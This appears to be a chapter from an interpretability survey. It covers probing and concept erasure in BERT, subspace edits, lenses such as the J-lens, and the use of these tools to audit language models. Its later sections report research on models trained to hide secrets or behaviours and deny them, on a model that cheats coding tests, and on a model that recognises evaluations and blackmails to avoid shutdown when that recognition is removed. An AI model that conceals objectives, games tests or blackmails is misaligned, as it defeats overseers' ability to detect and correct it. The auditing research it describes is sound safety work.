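In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) built on that inference to propose amnesic probing, a method for finding out which properties a model uses. They used INLP to remove grammatical and other properties from BERT's last layer, then measured how well the model could still predict words. Because any large edit does some damage, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Before any removal, word-prediction accuracy was about 94%.

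| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, such as subject | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity, such as a person | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
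| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The rank correlation between probe accuracy and word prediction after removal was close to zero. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that removing a property will do damage. A probe detects phrase boundaries far more accurately than the 59% it would get by always guessing the more common answer, yet removing them doesn't hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have used them at an earlier layer.

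The sizes of the other drops are much less reliable. BERT's activations have 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them, whatever those directions represent. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with INLP and with more targeted methods.

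| Property | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | LEACE | Random, same number as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than removing random directions, so its results can't show whether BERT uses them. LEACE removed at most 45 directions and passed the control every time. So the conclusion that BERT uses this information holds, but the drop for grammatical relations is about 7 points instead of more than 85. The 7-point figure could be an underestimate, because LEACE removes only what a linear probe can read and the rest of the network isn't linear.

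Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to one BERT layer at a time and found that removing part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11, although probes read it best at earlier layers. They also removed it from every layer of larger models. This raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left the error unchanged. An older removal method raised the error to 3.24, which is another reason to be careful about how much of the increase to attribute to losing the concept.

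These experiments show that a model uses grammatical information, but they do not show that this information remains intact when gender information is removed. Researchers could test this by removing gender information and checking whether the model still makes verbs agree with their subjects. Pronouns would be a harder case because choosing between "he" and "she" depends on both gender and grammar.

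### An edit that works for the wrong reason

Even an edit with exactly the intended effect can mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) examined experiments that take the part of an activation lying along some direction, or in some subspace, and replace it with its value from another input. They found that such an edit can activate a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour, and so make the model behave as if a feature had changed.

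Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is 1 in texts about a man and −1 in texts about a woman, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in every ordinary text, but a positive value would make the model write "he". The model normally chooses its pronouns in another way. A researcher takes the activation from a text about a woman, (−1, 0), and replaces its value along the direction (0.71, 0.71) with the value from a text about a man, (1, 0). This adds (1, 1), so the activation becomes (0, 1) and the model writes "he".

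The direction only looks like the gender feature, because half of it records gender without affecting anything and the other half affects pronouns without recording gender. Replacing both numbers in the activation gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the pronoun. Researchers can therefore catch this case by checking whether an edit along one direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation.

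Deleting the direction is just as misleading, because it turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5), which also makes the model write "he". An ordinary gender probe is unlikely to learn this direction, because the second number never varies in its training data. Methods that search for whichever direction changes the output most are more likely to find it.

Makelov and colleagues ask for more evidence that the chosen subspace is the one the model uses, though they do not reject such edits altogether. Which pathway changes the pronoun may not matter to someone who only wants it changed, but it matters a great deal for isolating a feature, because the edit in the example bypasses the pathway that normally handles gender.

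### Training features to overlap less

If features in existing models overlap too much for clean edits, researchers could try training models whose features overlap less. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (*Superposition Without Interference?*, 2026) did this with an SAE in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They trained the SAE with a penalty on the squared dot products between its decoder directions, then froze those directions and finetuned the language model to work with them. All information in that layer had to pass through the SAE.

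With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the toy model's bound implies a typical dot product of at least about 0.02. The researchers also prove that, for a simplified model, less overlap between directions lowers the limit on the average error an edit can add to the output.

To test the edits, the researchers found latents for twelve men's names and replaced one name with another while the model solved school maths problems, in 3,960 combinations. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The model solved about as many problems in both cases.

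Two other measures show how much else changed. The first is the share of the original answer's words that also appear, in the same order, in the edited answer. The second compares which latents were active in the two answers, and a score of 0 means no difference.

| Penalty | Share of the original wording kept | Difference in active latents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
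| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty does slightly better than none on both measures, but the two weaker ones do worse, even though they also reduced the overlap. If overlap were the main cause of spillover, we would expect steady improvement. The clearest benefit is therefore that edits succeed more often, which the city experiments call Cause. There is much weaker evidence that the penalty improved Iso.

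The test was also fairly easy because, as Miller and colleagues point out, changing a person's name doesn't affect the arithmetic. All twelve names were men's, so the pronouns could stay the same too. Replacing Mike with Mary would be more informative, because "he" should then become "she". A test that counts every changed word as spillover would penalize this correct edit. The results also come from models that the researchers retrained around the SAE, so they don't show that features in ordinary models can be edited this cleanly.

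### Features that act together

Even when feature directions are perpendicular, editing one feature can affect others if later layers multiply features together. In Othello, a disc's colour depends on both whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player, so changing only the turn would reverse the colour of every disc on the board.

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) looked for such interactions in OpenLLaMA-3B. He trained an SAE on a middle layer, then trained a second module to predict the part of each activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. This module used weighted sums of the latents and products of pairs of latents. It reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4%, but the weighted sums accounted for 95.5% of the correction.

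With both parts trained together, he also measured how much the model's predictions changed when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. The weighted sums alone reduced this error by 50.9%, and adding the products brought the reduction to 51.9%. Most of what the SAE had missed was therefore still linear, at least at this layer.

Editing a latent gave more direct evidence for interaction. Claflin trained another SAE on the activations inside the second module and chose the latent that responded most to differences in formality and emotion. He set this latent to several values and measured the change in the model's scores for four groups of words, such as "therefore" (formal and unemotional) and "totally" (casual and emotional). The effect on casual, emotional words was not the sum of an effect of formality and an effect of emotion (p = 0.027).

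This is suggestive, but it is one latent out of 7,500, tested on small word lists, and the p-value isn't very strong for a latent chosen because it stood out. A comparison latent showed no such pattern, which strengthens the evidence a little. Claflin also could not say what these latents represent, since the texts that activated them most strongly usually suggested that they responded to words like "that" or to closing brackets. A stronger test would use two features with clear meanings, such as gender and profession, and measure whether changing one alters the effect of changing the other.

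## A secret word: reading the inside of a network and reading its answers

Unlike Claflin's latents, a language model's outputs are easy to label. The last step produces a score for each token in the vocabulary, and we know which token each score belongs to. The numbers inside the model have no such labels, and we can't work them out from the model's behaviour.

### Why hidden numbers have no labels

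Training compares the model's scores with the token that comes next, then raises that token's score and lowers the others, so every output has its own target. The hidden numbers have no targets of their own, so training changes them only in ways that improve the scores, and many different hidden layers produce the same scores.

Suppose a network has three outputs and a hidden layer of two numbers, the first for French and the second for food. A French recipe gives (2, 1). Each output multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds the results. Now suppose we rotate the hidden layer by about 53 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y), and rotate each output's weights the same way.

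| Output | Weights | Score from (2, 1) | Rotated weights | Score from (0.4, 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beurre" (French for butter) | (1, 1) | 3 | (−0.2, 1.4) | 3 |
| "bonjour" | (1, 0) | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 |
| "butter" | (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1 |

The scores match for every input, not just this one. If the matrix W₁ computes the hidden layer from the input x, and W₂ computes the scores from the hidden layer, then

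W₂W₁x = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x

for any matrix A that has an inverse. The first network has a neuron for French and the second doesn't, but no amount of questioning could tell them apart.

A rotation preserves the angles between feature directions, but other choices of A can change them, so the network's answers don't determine whether two feature directions are at right angles. A change of coordinates doesn't affect whether a linear probe can read a feature. If a probe with direction v reads the feature from the original layer, the direction (A⁻¹)ᵀv gives exactly the same reading from the new one. A claim about a single neuron, however, may not hold in the new coordinates.

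A function that acts on each neuron separately removes most of this freedom, as it did for the rotated cat and car directions. With a ReLU, we can still reorder the neurons, or multiply one by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, but we can't generally rotate them.

Language models apply such a function inside each layer, but the layers pass information to each other through the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. In models such as Llama and Gemma, we could rotate the whole stream and adjust the surrounding weights without changing any answer. The individual numbers in the stream therefore need not mean anything, although directions in it can. Many of the probes and SAEs in earlier sections read this stream.

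### Carrying the output's labels inward

The running sum also suggests a way to label the inside. The final activation is a middle layer's activation plus everything the later layers add, so the middle layer already contributes to the final scores. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's output step directly to a middle-layer activation h:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

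W_U holds the output weights of every token, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. This works if the later layers leave the contents of h roughly where they are, which is less likely when h comes from an earlier layer.

The tuned lens tries to correct for this by fitting a matrix and a constant for each layer, so that the reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a third method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens:

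softmax(W_U norm(Jh)), where J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Each entry of J shows how much one number in the final activation changes on average when one number in h changes slightly. The researchers averaged over a thousand texts, and over the current and later positions in each. The J-lens therefore lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say at some point, not necessarily next.

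They compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, giving each layer's depth as a percentage of the whole model.

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Noise | Noise plus a learned constant | Noise |
| About 38% to 58% | Mostly fragments of words | The eventual output | Starts to find intermediate concepts |
| About 62% to 92% | Finds many intermediate concepts | The eventual output | Finds intermediate concepts |
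| Last few layers | The next token | The next token | The next token |

Which lens is most accurate depends on what it is meant to find. The tuned lens predicts the model's next token best at every depth, and the J-lens is worst at this through most of the network. But on six sets of prompts where the model had to infer an unstated concept to reach its answer, the J-lens found the concept most reliably and the tuned lens least. On one prompt with the answer "red", the J-lens found "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens read "red" from a depth of 38% onward. The tuned lens resembles a probe that learns the task itself, because a good prediction of the answer is little evidence of what the layer contains.

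Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these concepts. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they swapped the activation's values along the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swapping produced the intended answer in 70% of trials. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the "ant" direction was probably not just encoding the number 6.

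These labels cover only a small part of the activation, since the few J-lens directions active at one time account for at most 10% of the variance at any layer. But this part strongly affects what the model reports. The researchers had the model think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each item's representation into the part that J-lens directions could express, typically 6% to 7% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the first part for another item's put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. Some of this difference is expected, because the method selects directions for their effect on output. The result on unstated concepts is better evidence that the model also reasons with them.

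A model can use information that doesn't appear in the J-lens. Earlier work found a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represents the number of characters in a line. Sonnet 4.5 also breaks lines at about the right place, but no numbers appear in the J-lens while it does so. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to "65" but had no effect on where the model broke lines.

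### A word the model won't say

We can check a reading of an unstated concept only if we know what the concept is. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues therefore trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game, each with its own secret word, such as "smile" (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). Each model gives hints about its word but never says it or confirms a correct guess. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

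For the logit lens, the researchers averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the model's whole reply and excluded tokens that the reply contained. For the SAE, they took the latents with the highest average activation at the same layer and matched them to words. They compared both methods with several that use only the model's output. Each method had ten attempts per model.

| Method | Right at least once in ten attempts | Right on a single attempt |
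|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| More elaborate questioning | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, before the game | 15% | 2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three turns | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, best token | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE, best latent | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, best five tokens | 75% | 35% |
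| SAE, best five latents | 55% | 35% |

Both internal methods found words that direct questions never revealed. But the five-candidate rows allow up to 50 guesses per model instead of 10. With only 20 models, the gap between 70% and 75% is one model. The task also suits the logit lens, because every secret was a single token. The best method only read the hints, which the model had learned to make informative. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that this method would work on a model hiding an objective.

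A later study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two other kinds of secret. One model followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and another gave advice suited to the user's gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller model tried to guess each secret, with or without the internal methods.

An earlier draft of that study reported unrealistically good results from reading the inside of the secret-word models, because training only on the game had biased the activations towards the secret. To prevent this, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. The first 20 models seem to have been trained without this chat, so the internal results in the table may also be too favourable.

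On ordinary questions, tokens from the logit lens and information from SAEs still improved the guesses in most settings. The same kinds of information from the original model, before it learned the secret, barely helped, which shows that the readings came from the secret and not from the question.

Direct questions about the secret gave a different result. Starting a reply and letting the model finish it revealed the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. The internal methods also helped, but less. Nearly every method failed on the secret words. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations when it refuses. An internal reading can therefore miss information the model has learned if the prompt doesn't lead the model to use it. Asking for the secret word in another language worked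 better, which suggests that training had suppressed the English token more than the knowledge behind it.

The scores for words the model doesn't say can also contain clues. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens whose scores changed during finetuning. For a model whose secret word was "smile", the tokens that stood out included "photographers", "selfies", "emojis" and dashes attached to pronouns. Each score already belongs to a known token, so this method doesn't need a lens.

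### Hidden behaviour

Secret words are easy to score but unlike the problems that auditors worry about. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The team then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit its behaviour. An investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses at the behaviour, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

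With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three had another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue, so they used only the target model's output. The simpler versions, in which the investigator wrote the openings, gave no improvement.

The five internal tools were the logit lens, SAEs, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. For models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. Steering towards honesty did worst, with 22.3% success overall, partly because the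 steered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

Some of these failures came from the investigator. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only handled the test cases. The SAE found latents for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. In another case, latents about regulation and criticism of government helped the investigator discover a model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. Two of the output tools did better, with 15 of 16. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a fairly small model, and a more capable one might get more from the internal tools.

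The comparison may favour output methods because every hidden behaviour in AuditBench appears in the model's replies under some conditions. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow finetuning may leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which would favour internal methods.

The choice of lens also matters, and AuditBench came out before the J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried the J-lens on a model that secretly tried to please the system that scored it in training. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared regularly among the top 25 J-lens tokens, even when the user asked an arithmetic question. They never appeared in a comparison model without this objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions. But the researchers already knew the objective, and an investigator who didn't would have had to notice those two words among many others.

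### Activations put into words

A list of tokens doesn't say how the concepts fit together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text. A second, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to recover h. Training makes the reconstruction error small:

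L = average of |h − ĥ|²

where ĥ is the reconstructed activation. This is the same idea as an SAE, with a paragraph of text in place of the latents. The reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance.

A low error doesn't show that the text is true. If the verbalizer wrote "Monday" whenever the activation represented Tuesday, and the reconstructor turned "Monday" back into the activation for Tuesday, the loss would be the same. This is the change-of-coordinates problem with words instead of neurons. To keep the text meaningful, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text that came before each activation, which gave reconstructions that captured 30% to 40% of the variance. They then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far during further training. These steps make a private code less likely, but neither checks whether a particular sentence is true.

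The descriptions contain some false statements. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and don't trust the details. Readers can easily check claims about the text against the passage, but they have nothing comparable for checking claims about what the model is planning or suspects.

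Researchers can check such a claim by editing the description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In one case, the description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" when it reached the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The researchers edited the description to replace "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. The result is good evidence that the activation carried the planned rhyme, but not that the rest of the description is accurate.

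Another check is to look for a cause outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model believed the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

Two internal methods can also disagree. In one of these conversations, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian before the user's first obviously Russian cue, the word "vodka". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used the J-lens at those early positions and found no specifically Russian tokens. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so its choice of language didn't depend on that word. This fits the descriptions, but it doesn't show when the model first represented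 the user as Russian. The J-lens could have missed a representation that has no single-token name, or the verbalizer could have filled in a likely theme.

### When the answer misleads

A model's output is easy to read, but it may leave out the reason for the model's behaviour. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional test in which it could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an executive. It never did so in 180 attempts. The J-lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and in 71% of attempts the model wrote that the situation was a test.

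The researchers removed the J-lens directions for these and similar words, such as "simulation". The model then mentioned a test in only 3% of attempts, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Someone who looked only at the original behaviour would have underestimated the risk of blackmail. In most of the other attempts, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognizing the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. The experiment compared the edit only with no edit, so general damage from removing so many directions could also have contributed to the change.

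Evaluation awareness doesn't always appear in what a model writes. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model seemed to suspect a test without saying so. In the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the same method revealed unstated reasoning about how a grader would score the model's work. Nobody can check such readings against the model's true belief, but researchers can test whether the readings change when they should.

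Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues ran several such tests on a score for Opus 4.6. The score is the average J-lens log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for a hundred unrelated words.

| Test | Expected result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Steer along a direction found from paired prompts, one framed as a test and one as ordinary conversation | The score follows the steering | It did on all six sets of evaluations |
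| Rewrite evaluation prompts to look like real use | The score falls | It fell on all eleven sets, clearly on eight |
| Compare evaluations with real use | Evaluations score higher | 12 of 16 scored above real coding sessions, and 10 of 16 above real chats |

The first two results are encouraging, but the score could produce both by detecting artificial-sounding text rather than how the model interprets it. The third is weaker because six of the sixteen evaluations scored no higher than ordinary chats. The model may not have recognized those six as tests, or the score may have failed to detect that it did. The word "fictional" can also appear in the lens when a user is discussing a novel. The blackmail experiment is more direct evidence because removing the directions changed what the model did.

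The score also agreed fairly well with the natural language autoencoders, separating positions where a description mentioned being tested from other positions with an AUROC of 0.853. But only 198 of about 94,000 positions had such a description. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about a fifth of the 198 positions, and only about one alarm in 25 would be correct. The score is therefore more useful for comparing whole sets of evaluations than for deciding whether a model suspected a test at a particular moment.
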